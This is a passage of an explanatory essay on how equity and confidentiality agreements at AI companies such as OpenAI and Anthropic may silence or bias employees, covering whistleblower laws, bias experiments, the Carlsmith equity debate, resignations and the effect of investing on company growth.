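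The threat probably affected people unevenly. Barnes had signed, but said it had almost certainly never occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity. She had assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and lawyers later told her that the agreement was probably unenforceable. She had also sold all her OpenAI shares the year before, to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expected that refusing to sign would cost him most of what he owned. Even an unenforceable agreement can silence people, because few want to risk $2 million to test it in court.

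In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- allow current and former staff to criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
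- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request was the most ambitious, because it would have let staff break confidentiality when they thought nothing else worked. A company could reasonably worry that an angry employee would use it to publish valuable secrets. Some of the signers gave interviews. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* relays their complaint that OpenAI was putting profits and growth first, and Kokotajlo's accusation that it was "recklessly racing". The letter itself described no particular model or incident, so readers had to take the signers' general worries largely on trust.

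### What did Anthropic ask leavers to sign?

Anthropic also used secret non-disparagement agreements, though with much less money at stake. Neel Nanda, a researcher who later joined Google DeepMind, signed one in return for a cash payment when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months. He had no equity to lose. He hadn't seriously considered refusing the money, and later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak.

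The agreements became public in the summer of 2024, soon after OpenAI's. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements, under which some staff receive a payment when they leave, and in some contracts outside the United States. He said this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. Anyone who had signed was free to say so. Anthropic released Nanda from his agreement when he asked.

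McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that this was false, because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade signers from mentioning the clause. In a follow-up (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*), McCandlish did not deny that Anthropic had offered confidential agreements. He repeated that everyone could now talk about having signed one, but said Anthropic would keep honouring its obligations under, for example, mutual agreements.

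OpenAI put much more pressure on departing employees than Anthropic did, because those who refused its terms risked losing years of pay, while those who refused Anthropic's gave up a payment they had not yet earned. The secrecy had much the same effect on outsiders in both cases, because they couldn't tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had promised not to voice them. Publicity seems to have influenced both companies. Anthropic says it began removing the terms about a week after OpenAI's reversal, and it explained itself only after public criticism.

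### Carlsmith's terms on public writing

Before joining, staff can also negotiate the right to speak. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written about AI risk for years at Open Philanthropy, agreed terms with Anthropic before starting there in November 2025. His job was to help design the document that describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic has to approve anything he publishes specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He planned to keep Anthropic's communications staff informally updated.

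He used this freedom straight away in the essay announcing his move, which he showed to both employers first. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and said no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also accepted equity, despite the conflict of interest.

These terms give Carlsmith more freedom to state his opinions than to share what he learns at work. If he came to think that Anthropic was training Claude in a dangerous way, he would need Anthropic's approval to publish an article about it. He also expected to learn confidential information, and acknowledged that informal pressure could affect what he wrote. If he found he could no longer write about as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He was already well known for his writing when he negotiated these terms, and a junior engineer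 would probably find it harder to get them.

### Do stock options keep employees quiet?

Most evidence on whether equity discourages people from speaking out comes from cases of accounting fraud. A company that exaggerates its profits pushes up its share price, and the price usually falls when someone exposes the fraud. An employee with options therefore loses money by reporting it. If she can buy 10,000 shares at $20 each and the price is $30, her options are worth $100,000. If the news sends the price to $18, they are worth nothing for now.

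Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, tested whether companies take advantage of this. They compared 663 firms that faced shareholder lawsuits over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011 with similar firms, and with the same firms in other years. While the alleged misreporting went undiscovered, the sued firms granted ordinary staff options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at the similar firms. Fortune (2017) gives the increase as 14%, presumably after adjusting for other differences. Among the sued firms, those that granted more options to ordinary staff were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

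The pattern is consistent with the idea that options keep employees quiet, but also with other explanations. Companies did not grant options at random, and a firm with an inflated share price may grant more of them just because they are a cheap way to pay people. The sample includes only firms that were eventually sued, so it misses frauds that stayed hidden. Many employees who said nothing may not have known about any fraud. In a published discussion of the paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called its evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects.

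Equity could also encourage reporting. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a conference paper, sets out the argument that people with a long-term stake want to stop a fraud before it gets out of control. But it cites a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman, in which stock that managers could sell freely made them less willing to report. At an AI company, these incentives might push staff towards reporting internally. An engineer whose shares stay locked until May has good reason to tell her manager about a dangerous flaw, but she might lose money if the press reported it before she could sell.

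The comparison with AI is limited because exposing fraud nearly always hurts the share price, while a safety warning might leave it unchanged. Fraud is also clearly illegal, so an employee who discovers it knows she has found wrongdoing. A worrying test result is much more ambiguous, which probably makes it easier to find a respectable reason to keep quiet.

### What changes when a company lists on the stock market?

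A listed company has to publish much more than a private one, in a prospectus, quarterly and annual reports, and prompt notices of certain major events. Outsiders learned the details of Anthropic's share classes this way, after years of asking how its trust worked. But these rules exist for investors and don't generally require a company to publish its safety tests.

Listing also brings stricter rules on trading. Insiders may not buy or sell shares while they have *material non-public information*, meaning undisclosed facts that would matter to an investor, and may not pass it to a friend to trade on. Most listed companies also restrict many of their staff to *trading windows*, which typically open a day or two after quarterly results and close some weeks later. Staff can instead set up a plan to sell on fixed dates or at fixed prices, as long as they have no such information when they adopt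 it.

A test result showing that a model is dangerous could well be material. American courts treat a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and for uncertain events they weigh the event's likelihood against the size of its effect. Suppose a test result creates a one in five chance that Anthropic delays its main model, and a delay would cut the share price by 10%. The expected fall is 2%, or about $33 billion at Anthropic's value on 4 December. A researcher who sold her shares after seeing that result would be taking a serious legal risk.

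Another result might matter a great deal to the public but hardly at all to investors. For example, a test could show that a model makes it slightly easier to produce a poison, and the company could still release the model on schedule with a filter that usually blocks such requests. The result might not be material unless lawsuits or new regulation seemed likely. Even if a result is material, a listed company can usually stay silent unless a specific rule requires disclosure or silence would make its earlier statements misleading.

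Under these rules, a safety-minded employee who discovers that a model is dangerous and no longer wants to own any of the company may have to keep her shares until the news is public, though she can still resign. Big shareholders also lose some informal access, because a listed company that privately tells an investor something material must normally tell everyone, unless the investor agrees to keep it secret. Jaan Tallinn could still ask Anthropic's founders about a worrying test, but if they told him anything material, he couldn't trade until it was public.

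Warning someone outside the company isn't automatically insider trading. In 1973 a former officer of Equity Funding, an American insurance group, told the analyst Raymond Dirks about a huge fraud at the company. Dirks investigated and told clients, who sold their shares before the news broke. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Dirks had not broken the law, because the former officer wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing by telling him. A researcher who warns a regulator is far safer from an insider trading charge than one who tips off a friend who might trade on the information. She may still be liable for breaking her confidentiality agreement, unless a whistleblower law protects her.

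### Which laws protect people who speak out?

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Newer rules partly fill that gap.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people at the company | In force since January 2026 |
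| New York's general labour law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Any illegal act, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body | In force |
| EU whistleblower rules | Workers, contractors, shareholders and directors | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | The company or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Cover the AI Act since August 2026 |
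| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or a substantial and specific danger | The company or the federal government | Not passed |

The only danger SB 53 covers is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose an evaluator in San Francisco finds that a new model makes it easy to shut down hospital computers, and expects an attack to kill ten people and cost $300 million. SB 53 would not protect her on the grounds of danger alone, but it might if the company had also broken its own published safety rules, which the law requires large developers to follow. A colleague doing the same job in New York would have a better case, because New York's law has no such threshold.

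New York protects whistleblowers through its general labour law. Its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and has no whistleblower section. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

The European rules are unusual in protecting shareholders and directors, as well as staff, who report a breach of law they learned of through their work with the company. They can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But they don't cover conduct that is dangerous but legal, and an engineer in California would find it hard to use them against an American employer.

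In the United States, a stock market listing also gives staff some legal protection if they report suspected fraud against shareholders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay rewards for information that leads to large penalties. If Anthropic told investors that a model had passed its safety tests, the law could protect an employee who knew that it had failed and reported it. The law probably would not protect her if Anthropic had told investors nothing about the tests.

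Even a good law can be hard to use, because the employee has to show that she was punished for her warning. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 makes such cases easier to prove for the staff it covers. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

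The federal bill would protect far more people. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal so far, mainly because staff could report a danger without showing that anyone had broken the law. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. It offers no rewards, but would give whistleblowers six years to bring a claim, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A bipartisan draft from June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, it could weaken the existing rules by overriding parts of SB 53.

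Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and a Democratic colleague, Chris Coons, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which was still unsettled in mid-November, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. In late September Grassley also tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will then control both chambers. Unless Congress passes the bill or the amendment by then, Grassley will have to reintroduce the bill as a member of the minority.

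## Does owning equity change how people judge risk?

Whistleblower laws only help an employee who has noticed a danger and wants to report it. Owning shares could make both less likely. An employee whose savings rise with the company's value may sincerely see less danger than she otherwise would (*biased belief*). Or she may see the danger clearly and still argue for releasing the model because a delay would cost her money (*divided interest*).

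People usually know when their interests are divided, so they can stay out of the decision, or a manager can give it to someone else. But someone whose belief is biased thinks she is giving her honest opinion, and her integrity doesn't help much because nothing she is doing feels wrong.

A modest bias changes a decision only when the decision is close. Suppose a delay costs $1 billion and would prevent a possible $40 billion disaster, so the delay is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 2.5%. Without shares, an evaluator would estimate the chance at 3% and recommend the delay. If owning shares leads her to lower every risk estimate by 30%, she estimates 2.1% and recommends release. But if her unbiased estimate were 10%, she would estimate 7% and still recommend the delay.

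Researchers can test whether owning equity changes what people believe about risk, or only what they say in public, by paying them for accurate private estimates. People who are only shading their public statements should then report what they believe.

### Experiments that give people a side

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate a lawsuit based on a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from the driver who had hit him. The researchers randomly assigned the two roles and gave both people the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, each person privately guessed the amount awarded by a judge who had read the same evidence. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus. Every $10,000 in the settlement was worth $1 to the participants, and delay cost both sides money.

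On average, people playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,600 more than those playing the driver, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When people read the file before learning which side they were on, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

A slanted private guess couldn't help anyone in the negotiation and could lose them the bonus, so the gap is good evidence of biased belief. Everyone ended up with the same kind of stake, but people who had one before they started reading were much more biased than those who got one afterwards. Having a side seems to have mainly affected how people took in new evidence.

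*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes attempts to remove the bias. Telling people about it didn't narrow the gap. They expected their opponents to be biased but didn't correct their own guesses. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the gap from about $21,800 to $4,700.

An experiment in the economist Guy Mayraz's *Wishful Thinking* (2011) is closer to owning shares. He showed people charts of past prices and asked them to predict a later one. Some would earn more if the price was high, others if it was low, and everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy. Participants who wanted a steady income should have leaned towards the price that would hurt them, because the bonus would then offset part of the loss. Instead, people who gained from high prices predicted higher prices than people who gained from low ones. A bigger bonus for accuracy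 didn't reduce this bias. The bias was smaller when the charts left less room for doubt, but the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe is very uncertain.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, studied people who only worked for someone with a stake. Participants valued a fictional company that was up for sale, some as the buyer or seller and others as an auditor working for one of them. The auditors gave both a public and a private valuation, and they earned more the closer the private one was to the view of impartial experts. They favoured their clients in both, which suggests that they believed their own biased valuations. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment of this kind in which the private estimates of sellers' auditors were about 30% higher than those of buyers' auditors.

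The same article describes a test on 139 professional auditors, who judged whether five ambiguous pieces of accounting followed the rules. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for another firm that did business with it. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts. Professional training evidently didn't prevent this bias, though the questions were hypothetical.

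The lawsuit and price experiments assigned stakes at random, so they show that a stake can bias people's beliefs. They don't show how large the effect would be at an AI company. Participants spent a short time on a case they had no previous opinion about, with only a few dollars at stake. A safety researcher has colleagues who check her tests, and she may have thought AI was dangerous long before she owned shares. But she might never find out whether she judged a model correctly, and she has far more money at stake. None of these experiments tested whether $1 million biases people more than $10 does.

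The experiments also suggest that selling one's shares is only a partial remedy. The auditors became biased without owning any shares, so an employee who had sold all of hers might still favour her employer. Mayraz's participants had no employer or colleagues in the experiment, so a financial stake can be enough by itself to bias judgement.

### Drug studies and bankers' houses

The largest body of evidence on financial interests in research comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that were not. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, so if half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely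 to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

The evidence on side effects is much weaker. Sponsored studies seemed 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harms, but the uncertainty range was 0.64 to 2.93, so they could actually be either more or less likely to do so. This weakens the comparison with AI, because safety staff mostly look for harms.

These correlations could arise without biased beliefs. Manufacturers may pay for large studies only when a product already looks promising. They can also compare it with a weak alternative or leave disappointing results unpublished. On most standard checks of method, sponsored studies did about as well as the others. The review is therefore a better guide to the evidence that AI companies publish about their own models than to the private beliefs of their staff. A company chooses which tests to run and which results to release, so it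 can give an overly favorable impression even if every evaluator is honest.

*Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 drug trials. The lead researchers had financial ties to the industry in 76% of the trials with positive results and 49% of those with negative results. The source of a trial's funding didn't explain the difference. But only about a tenth of the lead researchers reported owning stock, and fees for advice were much more common. Companies may also prefer to hire advisers who already think well of their drugs.

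*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested whether people in a risky industry privately believed in what they were selling. It compared the home purchases of 400 managers who worked with mortgage-backed securities to those of lawyers and of stock analysts who didn't cover housing. If the managers had known that house prices were about to collapse and kept quiet to protect their bonuses, you would expect them to have sold their own homes or put off buying. On average they did neither, and some groups bought more property.

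So these managers seem to have believed in the boom. Their pay may have encouraged the belief, or optimists may have been more likely to join the industry. The same uncertainty exists at AI companies, because people who expect AI to go well have more reason to apply for jobs building it.

### Has anyone studied AI researchers?

No published study appears to link AI researchers' shareholdings to their views on risk or to the results of their safety tests. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of people with different employers.

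*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. The median answer was 5% in both industry and academia. Researchers in industry were slightly more hopeful about AI that could outperform people at every task. They gave an "extremely good" outcome a median chance of 12.75%, compared with 10% in academia, but both groups gave an "extremely bad" outcome 5%.

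This is some evidence against a large effect of employment on beliefs about catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence about equity, because "industry" includes many people who own nothing in a frontier AI company, and because most of the rise in these companies' value came later. People also tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so two groups can share a median of 5% even if their answers differ quite a lot.

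Where AI experts work does seem to matter for how much they trust companies. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company staff may be biased, or they may know about precautions that outsiders can't see. People who distrust companies may also choose to stay at universities.

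The two surveys are compatible if working in industry affects trust in companies more than it affects beliefs about AI in general. An employee could think there is a 10% chance of AI killing everyone and still be too confident that her own company is handling the risk well. Her confidence in the company may matter more than that estimate in a decision about releasing a model.

Even good data on shareholdings would be hard to interpret. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts are the least concerned about catastrophe. Safety staff at frontier companies know those concepts well, and many own valuable shares. A survey could therefore find that shareholders worry more than other researchers, even if owning shares had reduced each shareholder's worry.

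Researchers also have little information about who owns shares. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) counts papers on computers and human language that have at least one author from industry. Such papers usually list each author's employer but not the author's shares. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a 2024 article on AI policy that did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies. The five included a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms. They might have written the same article without those interests, but readers could not consider whether the interests had influenced it.

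AI companies could run a better test. Anthropic, for instance, could ask its safety staff for private forecasts of what each new model will be able to do, pay them for accuracy, and compare the forecasts of people with large and small holdings. It could also compare the same people's forecasts before and after they sell. The end of the main lock-up in May 2027 would help, because many employees will become free to sell at about the same time. The forecasts would only test judgements that can soon be checked, such as whether a model can carry out a certain cyberattack, so they couldn't show who was right about extinction.

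### What changes if an employee gives half her shares away?

In a hypothetical example without taxes, a safety researcher owns 100,000 shares worth $83 each and must advise on a delay that would cut the share price by 10%, or $8.30. She can give half her shares to charity, and the company will donate three more for each one she gives, as Anthropic does for some early employees.

| What happens to the shares | Her own loss from the delay | The charities' loss |
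|---|---|---|
| She keeps all 100,000 | $830,000 | None |
| She gives 50,000, the company adds 150,000, and the charities keep them | $415,000 | $1.66 million |
| She makes the same gift, and the charities sell before the delay | $415,000 | None |

Giving shares away halves her private interest in avoiding a delay, but it may increase her altruistic interest, because the charities now have twice as many shares as she started with. If she values a dollar for the charities as much as a dollar for herself, the delay now costs her the equivalent of $2.075 million, two and a half times as much as before. If she values a dollar for the charities at less than 25 cents for herself, the gift has reduced her total interest in avoiding the delay.

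An altruist has to weigh that loss against the danger. Suppose the fall in price is permanent and the charities can save a life for $5,000, which is near what the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates for its best options. The lost $1.66 million would have saved about 330 people. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a delay that lowered the chance of everyone dying by one in 25 million would save as many lives in expectation. So if she thinks the model might cause extinction, the charities' loss should hardly ever determine whether she favors a delay.

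The charities' money could determine her position when the danger is smaller. If she expected the delay to save ten lives, and the charities' money would save 330, she might oppose the delay for altruistic reasons.

For the largest risks, then, an altruistic shareholder's biased beliefs are probably a bigger worry than her conflicting interests. She would give up the money to prevent a catastrophe, but owning the shares may make her less likely to believe that one is coming. Giving the shares away might not prevent this bias. The participants who played auditors favoured clients whose gains they would never share, and a donor could become biased on behalf of her favourite charities in the same way. If the charities sell the shares before the decision, a fall in the share price will no longer affect them, and this reason for bias mostly disappears.

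### The argument under Carlsmith's essay

In a 2025 essay about joining Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith acknowledged that holding equity might distort his judgement. In the comments, readers and at least one Anthropic employee argued about whether he should accept the equity.

One commenter thought that people who judge whether a model is safe should make sure they don't stand to lose huge sums if they find it unsafe. The commenter applied this to people who shape or evaluate Claude's character, as Carlsmith was about to do. The commenter thought they would ideally sell shares in other AI companies too, but accepted that this is hard when AI makes up so much of the stock market.

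Another person replied that anyone whose judgement could be swayed by equity was probably wrong for the job. The first commenter answered that the danger will rarely be obvious, because people are still bad at measuring AI risk. Even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. Mayraz's results fit this argument well, since bias was larger when the charts were harder to read. Screening for good character would help with divided interest, but much less with biased belief.

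Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He described both effects, adding that what is best for a shareholder might simply not be best for the world. He planned to accept the equity for now, keep thinking about it, and give it up if his role or the situation made that seem right. His reasons included:

- He could give a lot of the money away.
- He also wanted it for himself, for security, a possible family and the freedom to fund his own projects or change careers.
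- Refusing equity wouldn't remove every financial interest, because he would still depend on his salary.
- He wasn't sure what the general rule should be. If safety staff had to accept much lower pay than other researchers, fewer good people might choose safety work.

Carlsmith was unusually open about weighing his own interests as well as altruistic ones. His last reason is an argument against low pay rather than against giving up equity, because a company could pay safety staff the same total in cash, a possibility he raised himself.

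His plan has a weakness, which is that owning the shares might already have biased him by the time he has to decide whether to sell. Someone who has come to see less danger will also see less reason to sell. If he wrote down in advance which events would make him sell, he could check his later judgment against that list. He also planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall. That should reduce his conflict of interest, but it may do less to prevent biased beliefs, because the participants in the experiments became biased over sums that could hardly have affected how they lived.

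Carlsmith is better protected from bias on questions he studied before he joined. He had already published his main arguments about AI risk, and he counted this in his favour. The lawsuit experiment supports him, since people who read the evidence before taking a side were much less biased. But he will keep seeing new evidence in his job, and he will read it as an employee and, once his equity vests, as a shareholder.

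The Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of their equity to charity, thought equity had only a tiny effect on their decisions. They said they hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when they argued internally for something commercially costly. They also reasoned that if they cared so much about the money, they would put more effort into reducing their taxes. They thought they were biased much more by their colleagues, their secure and high-status job, and the pleasure of being an insider. They estimated that choosing to live in Berkeley rather than San Francisco could matter ten times as much as owning the shares.

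The point about taxes is decent evidence that the employee isn't greedy, but weak evidence about whether their beliefs are biased, because people can be biased without being greedy. The predictions of Mayraz's participants leaned towards the outcome that paid them, even when the bonus for accuracy was bigger.

The claim about colleagues is more plausible, since the auditors' bias came from whom they worked for. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, also finds that industry-funded AI papers increasingly cite other industry-funded papers, which is some evidence that researchers with industry funding pay most attention to each other. But citations don't measure opinions about danger, and no study has compared the influence of colleagues with that of shares inside an AI company.

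The two influences are also hard to separate, because the colleagues own shares too. If several thousand people would all get richer from a successful release, some of the optimism in the office may come from their equity. An employee who sold her own shares would still hear that optimism every day. This supports the employee's view that one person gains little by selling, and suggests that changing how the whole company is paid could have more effect than many separate decisions to sell.

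Another commenter argued that having a larger bias is no reason to keep a smaller one, and that people at AI companies should give up equity and also plan how to resist their colleagues' influence. That is right if giving up equity costs little. Carlsmith could lose millions of dollars, some of which he might have donated, though giving up equity would still be simpler than finding new friends.

The most basic reply to the employee was that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money proves little. There is good evidence for this. In *Of Principles and Pens* (Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, 2001), 61% of the trainee doctors surveyed said drug company promotion didn't affect their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*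 (2020) similarly warns AI researchers that financial interests can influence people who sincerely believe in their own integrity.

The employee largely accepted the point. They still thought their view was justified, but said outsiders had no reason to trust it. The reply shows that the employee's introspection can't rule out bias, but it doesn't show that they are biased. A record of when they recommended something costly, and how those judgements turned out, would be better evidence. An employer could keep such a record, though most of it would probably be confidential.

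The commenters also discussed whether owning shares makes a warning more or less believable. An employee who calls for a delay may be more persuasive to her colleagues if she will lose as much as they will. But many outsiders think companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, and they see a shareholder's warning as just advertising.

### People who gave up their shares

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026 and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Mills reports that the post had more than 115 million views by the next day. In it, Coxon insisted that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone, and that this "is not a marketing stunt". His resignation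 removed the suspicion that he was saying this for financial gain, at least from his Anthropic shares, so he was more credible on this point than someone still waiting for those shares to rise.

The first of the shares Coxon gave up would have vested around early November, shortly before the company listed. The size of his grant isn't public.

Others gave up less. Beth Barnes sold her OpenAI shares and presumably kept the proceeds, while Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his but kept them. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably already received their stock.

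These cases show that a large financial stake doesn't always stop people from acting on their fears. People who speak out and stay at their companies show this too. For example, Huamani (2026) reports that two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon.

But none of this shows how common such bias is. News reports cover people who left and explained why, and an employee whose shares have made her less worried has no reason to do either. Suppose 1,000 employees would want to resign over safety if they owned no shares. Owning shares might change the minds of 100 of them, or of 990. Either way, the public might hear of only a handful of resignations, because many people leave quietly and others stay for their colleagues or visas.

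The people who give up shares are also unlikely to be typical. They may care less about money than their colleagues, have savings from another job, or have been at the company too briefly to feel attached to it. Coxon had OpenAI equity and had spent only four months at Anthropic, so his choice is a poor guide to what someone would do after five years there with most of their wealth in its shares.

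Giving up shares doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Someone who has given up a fortune because of a danger has a strong reason to keep believing in it. People whose careers depend on warning about AI have a similar reason, and a commenter on Carlsmith's essay said that pessimists should watch for bias too.

Counting the people who stayed wouldn't show whether owning shares had biased their judgment of risk. An employee biased by her shares would probably stay, but so would one who had examined the same tests impartially and found them reassuring.

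## Do safety-minded owners slow a company down or help it grow?

An investor who buys new shares gives the company money, and an employee gives it labour. Someone who buys existing shares gives it neither, though the purchase may raise the share price slightly. How much any of them speeds the company up depends on what would have happened without them, because someone else might have bought the shares at the same price or taken the job.

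### Buying shares on the stock market

A higher share price lets a company raise the same money, or pay its staff the same amount, with fewer shares. Economists call this a lower *cost of capital*, meaning that investors accept a lower yearly return. If investors want 10% a year, a new data centre is worth building only if the company expects it to earn at least that much, so more data centres become worth building when investors accept less.

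Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, studied how much the cost of capital rises when some investors refuse to own certain shares. They found that it depends almost entirely on three things: how much of all invested wealth the refusers have, how much of the market they avoid, and how closely the shares they avoid move with the rest. The standard textbook model of share prices gives a formula with the same ingredients. If both groups of shares are equally volatile, the cost of capital rises by roughly

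*m* × *q* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *γ* / (1 − *γ*)

Here *m* is the extra return investors want for owning shares instead of safe assets, *q* is the fraction of the market the refusers avoid, *ρ* is the correlation between the two groups of shares, and *γ* is the fraction of all wealth the refusers own.

In a 2025 summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the two economists put *γ* at under 2% in the United States and *q* at about a quarter. If *m* is 6% and *ρ* is 0.93, the formula gives about 0.004%. Their own estimate is 0.0044%, or 0.44 *basis points* (hundredths of a percent). On a $10 billion data centre, that would add $440,000 to the roughly $1 billion a year that investors already want.

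Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* reports an earlier estimate that divestment changes a company's cost of capital by 0.35 basis points. The estimate was 8 basis points using a trade group's much higher figure for the amount of socially conscious money. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton that the effect is so small because other investors will hold more of the unpopular shares "for almost no inducement".

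These estimates are for selling, but the same reasoning applies to buying. If a safety-minded funder pushes up Anthropic's stock price slightly, other investors sell to her and buy something similar. None of the estimates is for an AI company, though. Few listed companies only build AI models, so investors may find Anthropic harder to replace than an oil company, and the effect could be somewhat larger.

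A more convenient measure is the "contribution multiplier" from *Pricing Investor Impact* (Harris 2022), which is how much a company's assets grow when investors want to own one more dollar of it. Harris estimates that the average is about 3 cents, though it could vary widely between companies.

Suppose a funder buys $50 million of Anthropic stock on Nasdaq. The sellers get the $50 million, and at 3 cents on the dollar, Anthropic ends up with about $1.5 million more in assets than it otherwise would. Anthropic spent more than $7.3 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. That is over $40 million a day, so the extra $1.5 million would pay for less than an hour of computing.

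An investor who objects even to this can reduce her contribution at little cost. In the textbook model, her loss from holding too little of a stock grows with the square of the shortfall. If she gives up a tenth of the shares she would otherwise want, she loses only 1% of what she would lose by giving up all of them, but has a tenth of the effect on the company.

### Buying new shares in a young company

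Berk and van Binsbergen are much more hopeful about investors who put money directly into a company. That money could help a dangerous company as well as a good one.

Suppose the same funder had put her $50 million into a young company's first big funding round, which raised $125 million in total, about what Anthropic raised in 2021. If nobody else would have supplied the $50 million, the company would have raised 40% less without her. If there was a 70% chance that another investor would have taken her place on the same terms, her expected contribution is $15 million, still ten times what she would add on Nasdaq.

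Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, and received another $91.6 billion from selling new shares at its listing.

A safety-minded funder might speed a company up even if she is certain that another investor would replace her. If finding that investor would take three months, her money lets the company hire people and rent chips three months sooner. The other investor might also demand a bigger share of the company or a seat on the board.

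Buying new shares helps a company less once it is popular with investors. Most of the shares in Anthropic's public offering were new, but they first traded at about a third above the offer price. If one buyer had not bought, others would have bought those shares instead.

Employees can contribute more to a company's growth than most investors. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff brought in about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, or $6.6 million each. That average exaggerates what one more person adds, because Anthropic could usually hire the next-best candidate. It is an even worse guide to what safety staff add, since they may delay a release. But customers want truthful models that follow instructions, so research on getting AI systems to do what people intend can also help sell the product.

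### The value of a respected name

A start-up that claims to care about safety has to convince researchers who could work elsewhere. They can't easily check the claim, so they may look at who else has invested or joined. A respected person's name can also help the company win over investors, customers and officials.

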